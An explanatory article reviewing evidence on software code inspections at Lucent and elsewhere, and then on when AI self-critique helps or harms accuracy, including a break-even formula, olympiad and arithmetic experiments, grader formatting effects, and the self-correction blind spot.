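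Whenever a piece of code compiled without warnings, a researcher who had joined the project randomly chose how it would be inspected and by whom. The reviewers came from a pool of 11 experienced developers, five of whom worked on other projects. Each session had one, two or four reviewers besides the author. Some code went through two sessions with different reviewers, and sometimes the author had to repair the defects found in the first session before the second began. The researchers did not test two sessions with four reviewers each because of the cost.

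| Sessions | Reviewers in each | Repair between sessions | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | – | 7 (dropped) |
| One | 2 | – | 26 |
| One | 4 | – | 13 |
| Two | 1 | No | 18 |
| Two | 1 | Yes | 5 (dropped) |
| Two | 2 | No | 15 |
| Two | 2 | Yes | 4 (dropped) |

Unlike Fagan's inspectors, these reviewers searched for defects while preparing alone. They had no checklists, and nobody read the code from the point of view of a tester or future user. At the meeting, one reviewer paraphrased the code aloud and another led the discussion.

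The developers worried that a poor way of inspecting could harm the product, so the researchers agreed in advance to stop using any that proved ineffective or too slow. Early in 1995 they dropped three. One was a single session with a single reviewer, which was finding too few defects. The other two involved repairing defects between sessions. They were finding no more defects than the same sessions without repair, and authors felt they were doing the work twice. The version with two reviewers in each session also took a median of 20 working days from the request to the final meeting, compared with about 10 for the other arrangements. Most of the extra time went on scheduling the second inspection.

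Porter and colleagues found that, overall, the number of reviewers, the number of sessions and repairing defects between sessions had no significant effect on how many defects an inspection found per thousand lines. In more detailed comparisons, the only clear difference was that a lone reviewer in one session did worse than two or four reviewers. Four did no better than two, and splitting the same number of people between two sessions made no difference. Since labour rose with the number of reviewers, the team could have saved work by using two reviewers instead of its usual four, without any measurable loss.

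The result for lone reviewers rests on only seven inspections. However, all seven took place early, before the researchers dropped that arrangement, and inspections of every kind found more defects in the project's first months than later. If anything, the timing should have made lone reviewers look better.

An older IBM study supports the finding on larger teams. According to the 1995 review by Porter and colleagues, Buck collected data from 106 inspections of the same COBOL code, so differences in the code can't explain the results. Teams of three, four and five people, including the code's author, did equally well. Teams that covered fewer than 125 lines an hour found significantly more defects than faster teams.

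Four reviewers did no better than two, which is harder to explain. At Lucent, each member of a team of four found about as many defects in preparation as each member of a team of two. In the typical inspection, no two reviewers found the same defect in preparation, so four people should have brought almost twice as many defects to the meeting as two. But larger teams rejected more of the issues that their members raised, and Porter and colleagues suspected that some of those issues were real defects. They couldn't check, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained.

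The experiment may also have failed to detect a real advantage. Simulations for the study suggested that five inspections of each kind would be enough to detect a difference of 7.5 percentage points in the share of defects found. But that calculation depends on how evenly defects are spread through the code, and the number of defects found varied widely between inspections.

### Most objections were not about defects

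Only 13% of the issues in the 233 reports that Lucent's reviewers prepared before their meetings were true defects. Porter and colleagues defined these as faults that made the author change the code to meet its requirements or design, or to run more efficiently. About half of the issues were false positives, for which the author changed nothing. The rest concerned readability and coding style, and mostly came from reviewers disagreeing about conventions.

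The precision of these reports, as the term is used for AI reviewers, was 13%, or about 50% if requests to tidy the code count as correct objections. Lucent's authors could investigate an objection and decline it, which protects good code from a poor reviewer. The same reviewers would do more harm to an author, human or machine, who changed the code in response to every objection, about half of which would be mistaken.

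Porter and colleagues recommended leaving matters of style to automated tools or agreed standards, and concluded that better ways of finding defects would probably achieve more than rearranging the process further. A later analysis of the same data, Porter and Votta's *What Makes Inspections Work?*, supports this. The size of the code, what it did and who reviewed it explained 50% of the variation in how well inspections worked, while the structure of the inspection explained 3%. The 50% covers both the code and the reviewers, so it doesn't show how much a team would gain by choosing its reviewers more carefully. But the 3% suggests that the choice between one session and two is minor.

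### What meetings find and what they lose

Many developers shared Fagan's faith in the meeting. When Votta surveyed developers working on AT&T's telephone switch, 79% said that inspections work partly because of synergy, the idea that a group finds defects its members would miss separately.

Votta then measured what share of defects people first noticed in the meeting. In a set of design inspections at AT&T, it averaged about 5%, so if an inspection found 20 defects, reviewers on average already knew of 19 before the meeting. Watts Humphrey, who developed the personal reviews described earlier, had put the figure at about 25%. In the Lucent experiment it was 30%, with a lot of variation. According to an earlier report on that experiment, reviewers found nothing new in many meetings, while in some up to 80% of the defects were new.

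Porter and colleagues suggested several reasons why the figures differ. Votta studied designs, while their own figure comes from code. Design inspections usually have more reviewers, who together find more defects before the meeting. These reviewers may also prepare more thoroughly because a design error can do more damage.

McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*, looked for a further explanation in the habits of individual reviewers. At Lucent, high gains were associated with particular developers, whichever team they were on. Some developers searched for defects before the meeting and used the meeting to report them. Others read the code beforehand only to become familiar with it, then searched for defects at the meeting. Someone who postpones the search will find more at the meeting, whether or not working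 with others helps.

The researchers also checked their notes on the Lucent meetings, which were good enough to use for 40% of the inspections. In those inspections, only 30% of the new defects came up during or just after a visible group discussion. This measure is rough because a remark early in a meeting might help someone find a defect an hour later. But it suggests that people found many of the new defects simply because they were looking at the code a second time.

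A meeting can also lose defects, because reviewers may talk each other out of a real one or never raise it. Suppose three reviewers arrive with 20 different defects between them, the meeting drops three, and someone notices a new one. The final list has 18 defects, two fewer than if the reviewers had just combined their lists. Looking only at the new defects, about 6% of the final list, would make the meeting seem slightly beneficial.

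The fair comparison is therefore between a meeting and the same amount of extra time spent working alone. McCarthy and colleagues set up this comparison with 21 graduate students in teams of three. Each team inspected two requirements documents, one for a car's cruise control and one for a system that monitors water levels in a steam plant. Every inspection had two phases of up to two and a half hours, and the teams used three methods:

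- Members read the document without taking notes, then met to find defects.
- Members searched for defects alone, then met to combine their findings and look for more.
- Members searched alone, then searched alone again, and the researchers combined their lists.

The teams that never met found the most defects. Their advantage came entirely from the second phase, when a second private search found more new defects than a meeting did. Porter and Votta report the same pattern after adding 27 professional developers to the experiment, and they found no significant difference between the two methods that included meetings. The people who wrote the documents did not attend these meetings to answer questions, so a normal inspection meeting might do somewhat better.

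In another experiment, Johnson and Tjahjono (1998), in *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?*, had 24 groups of three review software with and without meetings. Reviews with meetings took significantly more effort, and the groups did not find significantly more defects in them. However, meetings significantly reduced false positives, and participants preferred them. *Assessing Software Review Meetings* (Porter and Johnson, 1997) re-analysed the two independent experiments within a common framework and found strikingly similar results.

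The strongest result against meetings comes from *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* (Biffl and Halling, 2002), a study of 31 teams that inspected a requirements document. The combined lists of each team's members contained significantly more defects, at every level of severity, than the lists the teams produced after meeting. Teams that put more effort into their meetings found more new defects there, but on average teams lost more defects in meetings than they gained.

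Biffl and Halling also found that reviewers were less likely to drop a defect at a meeting if several of them had noticed it beforehand. But the defects that only one reviewer finds are the ones that justify adding reviewers, and at Lucent they made up nearly all the defects found in preparation. A group that requires agreement before it accepts a finding will tend to discard what its extra members contributed, and a vote among AI reviewers could have the same effect.

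The 1995 review by Porter and colleagues lists several reasons why people perform below their potential in meetings. Some leave the work to others, follow the majority or keep quiet for fear of sounding stupid. One person may dominate, and others may not understand a colleague's point well enough to build on it. Each of these is a reason for human reviewers to write down their findings before hearing anyone else's, though not all of them would affect a group of AI models in the same way.

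Meetings are still useful for filtering out false positives, which counts of defects found ignore. At Lucent, meetings removed about 26% of the issues that reviewers brought. True defects were 13% of the issues before the meetings and 18% of those recorded at them. Without a meeting, someone else has to filter the issues. Votta proposed that the author meet each reviewer separately, with or without a moderator, and estimated that this would take less effort than a group meeting for any team of up to 20 reviewers. Without a moderator, though, authors judge objections to their own work, which is much of what Fagan's rules were meant to prevent.

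### Giving reviewers different jobs

If reviewers find different defects without any prompting, the simplest way to find more is to add reviewers. In N-fold inspection, several teams inspect the same document independently, and one moderator merges their reports. In the main trial, described in the 1995 review by Porter and colleagues, 27 graduate students in nine teams inspected a requirements document that the researchers had seeded with 99 defects. The average team found 35% of the defects and the nine teams together found 78%, but no defect was found by all nine.

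The improvement took much more work. The trial used 324 person-hours, or 36 for each of the nine teams. A single team found about 35 defects, at roughly one person-hour each. The other eight added about 43, at nearly seven person-hours each. If the teams' misses had been unrelated, together they would have found about 98% of the defects. They found fewer, so some defects must have been hard for every team to find. The trial also didn't test whether the students needed to be in teams. They might have done as well or better by working alone and merging their 27 lists.

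David Parnas and David Weiss argued that people in an ordinary design review receive too much material and can get away with reading it passively. Their active design reviews instead give each reviewer a questionnaire about one aspect of the design, such as whether its assumptions are detailed enough to build the functions that depend on them. Reviewers have to study the document to answer, and some questions require them to write code that uses the design. Reviewers who can't write it have found a problem, even if they noticed nothing wrong while reading. Fagan used the same idea when he had the coder explain how to implement the design.

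Parnas and Weiss tried their method on the design of flight software for a US Navy aircraft, but their evidence was anecdotal. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, tested a related idea in a controlled experiment. They divided 48 graduate students into 16 teams, which inspected the cruise control and water level documents using one of three methods. All the students received a list of the kinds of fault that such documents contain, including missing functions and ambiguous information. Some had only this list. Others also had a checklist of more detailed questions, for example whether every interface was clearly defined. The rest used scenarios, which are step-by-step procedures for finding one class of fault, and each team member had a different one.

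Teams with scenarios found a larger share of the faults than the other teams. Their members were better at finding the faults their own scenario covered and no worse at finding others. Teams with checklists did no better than teams with no method. This counts against Fagan's early advice, but these checklists drew on questions from several companies, while Fagan's inspectors also had a ranking of their recent errors, which may be more useful.

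The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent (*Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections: A Replication Using Professional Subjects*). The researchers acknowledged a weakness in both versions. Teams that started with scenarios had to use them again for the second document, because people who had learned the procedures might have kept using them even when assigned another method. Those teams therefore never used another method, and they may just have been better inspectors.

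An independent group in Italy then repeated the experiment with the original materials and found no evidence that scenarios helped (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997, *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*). They did confirm that meetings failed to raise the number of defects found. They mention difficulties in using the materials with people from a different culture and with different skills. The documents were mostly written in a formal tabular notation, and the students in the original experiment were taking a course in formal methods. A procedure for checking such tables may be of little help to someone still learning to read them.

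Perspective-based reading asks each reviewer to read a document as one of the people who will use it. One reviewer might read a specification as the tester who has to write tests from it, and another as the designer who has to build from it. Fagan's teams had similar roles, but perspective-based reading adds instructions on how to carry them out. In three studies with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom, developers did better at finding defects in code with perspective-based reading than with checklists. The first was a quasi-experiment, which controls less tightly than a randomised trial for differences between the people using each method, and the other two repeated it.

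If perspective-based reading does work, a reviewer may need only a point of view and a few good questions, not detailed instructions. In *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, Lanubile gave 43 graduate students either detailed perspective-based procedures or short checklists written from the same perspectives. There was no evidence that the procedures made the students more effective or efficient, and they preferred the checklists. Because every student had a perspective, the experiment can't show whether having one helps.

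Reviewers also need to understand what they are reading. The 1995 review by Porter and colleagues describes a company where inspections had reduced the number of defects found in testing but not the number that customers reported. Stan Rifkin and Lionel Deimel suspected that its developers had learned how to run an inspection but not how to analyse a program. They gave one group of 30 to 35 people a day and a half of training in reading programs. Defects reported by that group's customers fell by 90%, while two similar groups without the training saw no change. Because only one group was trained, something else that happened there could explain part of the fall. Even so, the fall was much larger than any change that rearranging the teams produced at Lucent.

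### From inspection to code review

Lucent put some of these findings into practice with a web-based system called HyperCode. Porter and Votta explain that much of the delay in an inspection came from people waiting for each other. HyperCode therefore had no inspection meeting. Reviewers read the code on their own and posted their findings, which the others could see almost immediately. The author could start repairs as soon as the first findings appeared. In early results from teams in Illinois and New Jersey, inspections took about 25% less calendar time, with no apparent drop in the number of defects found.

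Pull request review today works in much the same way. Colleagues comment online when they have time, and the author responds while others are still reading. This removes the scheduling problem that made inspection slow on large projects, and the experiments on meetings suggest that reviewers should still find almost as many defects. But it can also remove the moderator, a change those experiments did not test. The author may then choose the reviewers, and the final version may go unchecked unless the team requires a check.

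Sharing findings immediately is also a doubtful improvement. It stops two people from reporting the same defect, but Lucent's reviewers rarely did that. A reviewer who has already read a colleague's comments may look in the same places, or assume that the rest of the code is fine. HyperCode removed the meeting, shared the findings and let repairs start early, all at the same time, so we can't tell from its early results whether sharing helped or did harm. A team that wants independent opinions can hide the comments until every reviewer has finished, which takes no extra labour and still avoids a meeting.

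## When does self-critique make an AI's answers worse?

Lucent's authors could decline a mistaken objection. In self-critique, one model raises the objection, decides whether to accept it and writes the new answer. If it accepts objections too readily, it will replace correct answers. Whether that makes a set of answers worse overall depends on how many were right to begin with and how good the criticism is.

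### The break-even point

Two numbers are enough to simplify the earlier formula for the change in accuracy. Let *g*, for gain, be the share of all wrong answers that end up right (*R* × *r* in that formula), and let *h*, for harm, be the share of all right answers that end up wrong (*F* × *d*). With *a* still standing for first-pass accuracy,

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *g* − *a* × *h*

Repairs and damage cancel out when the two terms are equal, which gives

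break-even accuracy = *g* / (*g* + *h*)

Review improves answers on average when the author's accuracy is below this level and makes them worse when it is above. So if the author keeps improving while the reviewer stays the same, review must eventually become harmful, unless the reviewer never turns a right answer into a wrong one.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows that the requirement rises steeply with the author's accuracy, *a*. To break even, the share of wrong answers the process repairs (*g*) must be at least *a* / (1 − *a*) times the share of right answers it damages (*h*). That multiplier is 3 when the author is right 75% of the time and 19 when it is right 95% of the time. At 95%, a process that damages more than one right answer in 19 will lower accuracy even if it repairs every error.

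Reitich had a model revise 357 short programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them, or 7.8%. When the model also received material that another model had written, it broke 100. If 95% of a set of programs already worked, revision at even the lower rate of damage would break more programs than it fixed, even if it repaired every faulty one.

If *g* and *h* stay the same from one round of self-critique to the next, each round closes the same fraction of the gap between the current accuracy and the break-even point. Accuracy therefore rises if it starts below that point and falls if it starts above. Yang, Zhang and colleagues derive a formula of this kind in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, in which accuracy approaches a fixed level. If the first round makes answers worse, more rounds won't recover the lost accuracy unless they work differently.

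### One hundred olympiad problems

Published studies often give only accuracy before and after revision, which is not enough to calculate a break-even point. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, recorded the outcome of every rejection. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, wrote the answers and solved 52 of 100 olympiad mathematics problems at its first attempt. Every problem had a numerical answer, so a program could grade the results.

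Each reviewer received the same 100 solutions, without the answer key, and had to accept each one or reject it with a written critique. Gemini then saw its solution and the critique, and revised once. The reviewer was Gemini itself in one condition and a cross-family model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, in another.

| | Gemini reviews itself | gpt-oss-20b reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 41 of 48 | 27 of 48 |
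| … and repaired | 9 | 12 |
| … and changed to another wrong answer | 23 | 12 |
| … and left unchanged | 9 | 3 |
| Right answers rejected | 18 of 52 | 1 of 52 |
| … and damaged | 3 | 0 |
| … and left unchanged | 15 | 1 |
| Precision | 69% | 96% |
| Right after revision | 58 | 64 |

Self-critique rejected 59 answers, fixed nine and made three worse. The gain of six points was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.146). Self-critique also more than tripled the number of tokens used, the pieces of text that models process and companies charge for.

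Here *g*, the share of wrong answers repaired, is 9 out of 48, or 18.8%, and *h*, the share of right answers damaged, is 3 out of 52, or 5.8%, so the break-even accuracy is about 76%. At the same rates, an author that starts with 90 right answers out of 100 would repair about two of the ten wrong answers, damage about five of the right ones, and end up with 87 right.

The 76% break-even point is rough because it depends on only three damaged answers. With one damaged answer it would be 91%, and with six it would be 62%. The rates also might not hold for other problems. In Reitich's arithmetic experiments, one model solved problems after reading another's solution. When the mix of easy and hard problems changed, accuracy predicted from rates pooled over both kinds was off by an average of seven points.

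### Why so few right answers were damaged

Gemini rejected 18 of its own right answers, more than a third of them. One problem involved circles through sets of three points, and Gemini correctly answered 17. In its critique, it objected that the solution had assumed the circles were all different, and cited a well-known theorem about a circle through nine points. It then changed its answer to 7.

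Gemini changed only three of the 18 correct answers that the reviewer wrongly rejected, and all three became wrong. It returned the other 15 unchanged despite the critique. Tanveer concludes that the damage rate was low because Gemini tended not to revise its answers, and that the low rate is little evidence of a good reviewer. If Gemini had given in to all 18 false rejections, it would have ended with 43 right answers instead of 58, nine fewer than with no review.

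Gemini kept 15 of the 18 right answers that it had rejected in review (83%), but only nine of the 41 wrong ones (22%). Reluctance can't be the whole explanation, because a uniform reluctance would have led Gemini to keep similar shares of both. Gemini may have been able to tell good objections from bad ones when revising, or it may have solved each problem again and reached the same answer more often on problems it could do. Either way, the revision corrected many of the reviewer's mistakes, and an instruction to act on every criticism would remove that protection.

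Ignoring criticism is harmful when the criticism is right. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) compares two ways of organising a group of models to solve hard mathematics problems. In one test, the reviewer's precision was 88% in the first arrangement and 72% in the second. But the next answer used only 9% of the useful critiques in the first arrangement, compared with 74% in the second. The second arrangement also made more repairs. Ideally, the author would accept good objections and ignore bad ones, but a model that could do this reliably would have little need for a reviewer.

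### What the other reviewer did better

The cross-family reviewer caught fewer errors than Gemini but was the only one that clearly improved the results. It rejected 28 answers, 27 of them wrong. Gemini then corrected 12 of these and made no correct answer wrong, a gain of 12 points (*p* = 0.0005). Tanveer therefore recommends choosing reviewers for their precision, not for the number of errors they find.

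But the two final scores, 58 and 64, do not differ significantly (*p* = 0.238). The evidence that the reviewers behaved differently is much stronger. Gemini rejected 17 right answers that gpt-oss-20b accepted, while gpt-oss-20b rejected no right answers that Gemini accepted.

Why the two reviewers differed is less clear. Gemini may judge its own work in a peculiar way, or gpt-oss-20b may be better at checking this kind of mathematics. The experiment had one author and one capable outside reviewer, so it can't separate these explanations. A third reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B, could solve almost none of the problems. It rejected two answers, and neither changed, so coming from another model family was not enough.

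To stay within a provider's limits, Tanveer also showed the reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so they could not check the early steps of long ones. Even with this shortened input, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews broke off before reaching a verdict and counted as acceptances. This lowered its recall and may have hidden a few false rejections.

### How the early gains disappeared

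Several papers from early 2023 reported that models improved when they criticised their own reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated some of those experiments without giving the models any outside help. They used the usual loop of answer, feedback and revised answer. Accuracy on school arithmetic (GSM8K) and on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) changed as follows:

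| Model | Test | First answer | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Arithmetic | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | Arithmetic | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | Everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Arithmetic | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Everyday knowledge | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

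In the earlier papers, revision stopped once an answer matched the answer key, so it could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. In the formula, this sets *h* to zero. When Huang and colleagues used the key in the same way, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on arithmetic and from 75.8% to 89.7% on everyday knowledge. The key also helps the model narrow down multiple-choice questions, because having to try again tells it that its last choice was wrong.

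The total number of right answers doesn't show how many answers a revision corrected and how many it made wrong. On 200 arithmetic questions, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers to 183 after one round of self-critique. Reitich points out that only nine answers were wrong at first, so the revision corrected between zero and nine answers and made between eight and 17 wrong. With the answer key, GPT-4 reached 195, which must mean it corrected four answers and made none wrong.

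Llama 2 lost far more accuracy than GPT-4 did, although it started with many more errors to correct. This is consistent with the break-even formula, because a weak model can also be a weak reviewer, and if it changes answers more or less at random, its break-even point will be very low. GPT-3.5's sharp drop on everyday knowledge questions probably has a similar cause. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that test often look relevant, so asking the model to reconsider pushes it towards one of them.

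Rewording the prompt changed the size of the losses but didn't produce a gain. GPT-4-Turbo's arithmetic score fell by 3.5 points after one round of self-critique when it was asked to "report any serious problems you find", and by 0.5 points when it was asked to verify the answer and explain. The second wording also reduced Llama 2's loss in arithmetic, but increased its loss on everyday knowledge. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) measures how well models keep right answers and how well they fix wrong ones, and reports that prompts that improved one tended to make the other worse.

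Other early gains came from poor first instructions. In one task, a model had to write a text that used a long list of given words. The request for feedback described the task more fully than the first prompt did, and self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller description into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

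In a 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues found experiments across the literature that they call unrealistic or unfair. Unrealistic experiments rely on information that a real user would not have, such as the right answers. Unfair ones start from a worse first answer than the model could have given with the same information. After setting such studies aside, they found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves in general tasks just by following prompts, except in some tasks unusually suited to self-correction.

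Kamoi and colleagues add that studies often fail to compare self-correction with other methods that use the same amount of computation. One round of self-correction takes three calls to the model, which a user could instead use to generate three separate answers and choose the most common. Huang and colleagues compared this kind of voting with debate, in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticise each other's answers. With nine responses per question, debate got 83.0% of arithmetic questions right, and voting got 88.2%. A method can therefore improve on the first answer and still be less accurate than a vote that uses the same number of responses.

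### Does the reviewer improve along with the author?

If a model's judgement of its own answers improves as fast as the answers do, the break-even point rises and self-critique won't necessarily make the answers worse. Newer experiments give mixed evidence on whether this happens.

DeepSeek, the strongest of the three models that Li tested, repaired the smallest share of its own errors. It got 94% of the arithmetic problems right at first, against 66% for GPT-3.5 and 70% for Claude 3 Haiku. Li suggests that strong models make fewer errors but deeper ones. A model that slips in a calculation will often get it right the second time, but one that has misread the problem will probably misread it again. People reviewing their own work show a similar difference between slips and misunderstandings.

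The evidence for this explanation is thin. DeepSeek's repair rate is based on only 30 errors, so its true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' rates. The models also classified their own errors. GPT-3.5 attributed 62% of its errors to calculation, while DeepSeek attributed only 22%. All the published shares are close to eighths or ninths, which suggests that each model classified no more than a handful of errors.

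Li also let the models check and solve again for up to three rounds. The weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, then repaired 68% and 61% of their errors, while DeepSeek repaired only 20%. But the test included only wrong answers, so it didn't measure how often the models would damage right ones, and three rounds would have given them three chances to do so.

Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, studied the answers that five models changed during self-correction and debate on mathematics and science questions. In all 14 combinations they analysed, most of the changed answers (53% to 94%) were wrong afterwards. They conclude that extra rounds of review can't be expected to help unless that share falls.

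Changing an answer lowers accuracy only if the original answer was right, so accuracy can rise even when most of the changed answers are wrong. Replacing one wrong answer with another wastes effort but leaves accuracy the same. In Tanveer's experiment, half of the changes that followed the cross-family reviewer's objections ended in a wrong answer, yet accuracy rose by 12 points. In one of the combinations that Nilayam and colleagues tested, copies of GPT-4.1 debated competition mathematics, and accuracy rose by 8.5 points even though 84% of the changed answers were wrong.

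Nilayam and colleagues report that GPT-4.1's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 66.5% to 64.5% when it corrected itself, but their figures are hard to interpret. The model changed about 22% of its answers, and a third of the changed answers were then right, which should have raised accuracy by about seven points. For accuracy to fall by two points instead, it must have lost about nine points' worth of right answers. Yet they state that fewer than 2% of the changes replaced a right answer. Answers that the grading program couldn't read may account for some of the difference. The fall is small, but it shows that a model from 2025 could still lose accuracy by correcting itself, as GPT-4 had.

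Models also differ greatly in how often they change their answers. On the same science questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed only 5% of its answers. When a model revises so rarely, self-critique can't raise or lower its accuracy much.

A better view of recent models comes from Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, who found gains on most of their tests but also published how many answers went each way. On a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, their figures give these rates:

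| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 35.0% | 84.0% |
| Share of wrong answers repaired | 20% | 25% |
| Share of right answers damaged | 38% | 3.5% |
| Break-even accuracy | 34% | 88% |
| Right after revision | 34.5% | 85.1% |

Both changes in accuracy are small enough to be chance, but the models differed greatly in how often they spoiled right answers. Haiku had plenty of errors to repair but gained nothing, because it also spoiled more than a third of its right answers. Gemini repaired errors at only a slightly higher rate, but it left right answers alone, which raised its break-even point just above its accuracy. Stronger models therefore don't necessarily lose accuracy through self-critique, although Gemini was close to the point where it would.

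Haiku's worst result came in Codenames, a word game in which a player gives a one-word clue to several target words. When it could reconsider, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. It replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, so its review was hardly distinguishing good clues from bad ones.

Choosing between answers also tests a model's judgement, without requiring it to repair anything. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had two models produce eight answers to each of 86 competition mathematics problems and then pick one. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 54.7% of the problems, but picked a right one on only 41.9%. The model that was better at producing right answers had the larger gap between these two rates. This suggests that the ability to judge answers had not improved as much as the ability to produce them, though two models are too few to establish a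 trend.

*The self-critique paradox* (2025), from the company Snorkel AI, reports the most dramatic recent figures, from a small test in which two models answered 50 questions about images and then went through five rounds of criticism and revision. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 98% to 57% on the questions where it had started well, and rose from 0% to 60% on those where it had started badly. In one case, it changed a correct "yes" to "no" after reporting a two-pixel difference that did not exist.

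The pattern matches the formula's prediction, but the way Snorkel AI grouped the questions would produce some of it anyway. A group chosen because it scored 98% has little room to improve, and a group at 0% can't get worse. Some of the change would probably have appeared if the models had answered the questions again without criticism, but the article doesn't include that comparison. The gain on hard questions also comes from only three questions that improved. Over all the questions, accuracy fell by about 10%.

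### When the grader cannot read the answer

In all these experiments except the word games, a program had to find the final answer in the model's text. Such programs usually mark a response wrong if they can't find an answer in it. A revision can therefore appear to repair or damage an answer when only the format has changed. For example, a model may reach its length limit before stating its result, then state it in the revision.

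In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) measured how much this matters by splitting each change in accuracy into a part from questions where the program could read both answers and a part from questions where it could read only one. They tested the Qwen3.5 models and a few others on questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

The four-billion-parameter Qwen model seemed to lose 6.8 points in arithmetic when it revised its answers, but the prompts often led to cut-off answers, and almost all of the loss came from answers that were unreadable. With better prompts and more room to answer, the same model seemed to gain 1.0 point. The nine-billion-parameter model appeared to gain 14.5 points on a test of general knowledge, but the gain was only 0.8 points on questions where both the original and revised answers were readable.

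The readable pairs could miss a real improvement because they leave out the questions the model had most trouble finishing. Chen and colleagues therefore took the models' existing reasoning and forced the models to end it with a valid answer. The general-knowledge gain was then 5.3 points. So formatting explained most of the apparent gain, but perhaps not all of it, because having to state an answer may also help a model settle on one.

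After removing the effects of formatting, Chen and colleagues found that self-correction harmed mainly the smallest models. Those with 0.8 billion and two billion parameters lost between 2.3 and 5.3 points in five of six tests. Models with four to 12 billion parameters rarely changed a readable answer, and their accuracy usually stayed about the same, except for small gains on short factual questions. In a rougher test of two much larger models, apparent gains of up to 27.5 points came entirely from answers that had been unreadable at first.

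This weakens the evidence on both sides. Huang and colleagues added formatting instructions to their prompts, which should have limited the problem, but we can't tell from their totals whether any of GPT-4's lost answers were merely unreadable. An answer that breaks off before the end is still a failure for the user, but the remedy is a higher length limit or a clearer instruction, not criticism of the reasoning.

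A model could also avoid damage by revising only the answers it is unsure of. This would lower the false rejection rate if its confidence reliably indicated which answers were right. Chen and colleagues tried several measures of confidence, including the probability a model assigned to its own answer and the confidence score out of 100 it gave when asked. The smallest models made enough errors for this filter to be worthwhile, but their confidence was too unreliable. The larger models' confidence was more informative, but they changed so few answers that even a perfect filter would have scored at most 3.6 points higher than the better of always revising and never revising.

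## Why does a model judge its own work differently, and does a fresh session help?

In the break-even formula, a reviewer's recall and false rejection rate are fixed, but the same model can judge the same text differently depending on where the text appears. Chat models read a conversation as a series of turns labelled as coming from the user or the assistant, which is the model itself. A model's latest answer is in an assistant turn. If a user copies that answer into a new conversation and asks for a review, it is in a user turn, as a stranger's work would be. Several experiments have moved text between user and assistant turns to see what changes.

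### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compares how models respond to identical errors in the user's message and in their own replies. In one example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes, and the error is "The answer is 3". The model objects and gives the right answer when the error is in the user's message, but ends its turn without comment when its own reply starts with those words. The model evidently knows the right answer, so ignorance can't explain why it lets the error stand.

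Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and measures it by how often the model still reaches the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the errors in user messages, but from only 20% of the same errors in its own replies, has a blind spot of 75%. Tsui tested 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. The errors ranged from slips in trivial questions to mistakes that models had made in harder mathematics. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across these models. For two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, it was 52.5% and 41.4%.

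Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui chose the word because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, often begin with it when they continue from an error. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, perhaps because they learn from different data. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "but" and "however" in collections of training conversations. In five ordinary collections, at least three quarters of the examples had none. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example had 30 in one and 170 in the other. People who write example answers for training seldom include a mistake and its correction, so an ordinary model sees few replies that correct themselves. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

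Tsui also compared the internal states of two small models when they read an error in a user's turn and when they read it in their own. Shifting the internal state towards the user-turn pattern made the models correct more of their own errors, although the text stayed the same. The position of an error in the conversation therefore affects whether a model corrects it, at least in these two models. "Wait" barely moved the internal state in that direction, so it probably works in some other way.

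The 64.5% still calls for caution. All of Tsui's items contained an error, so the tests didn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. Most of the errors were also planted. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors in a user's message, they caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share that a model could have caught in its own reply. The models may be unable to recognise the rest wherever they appear.

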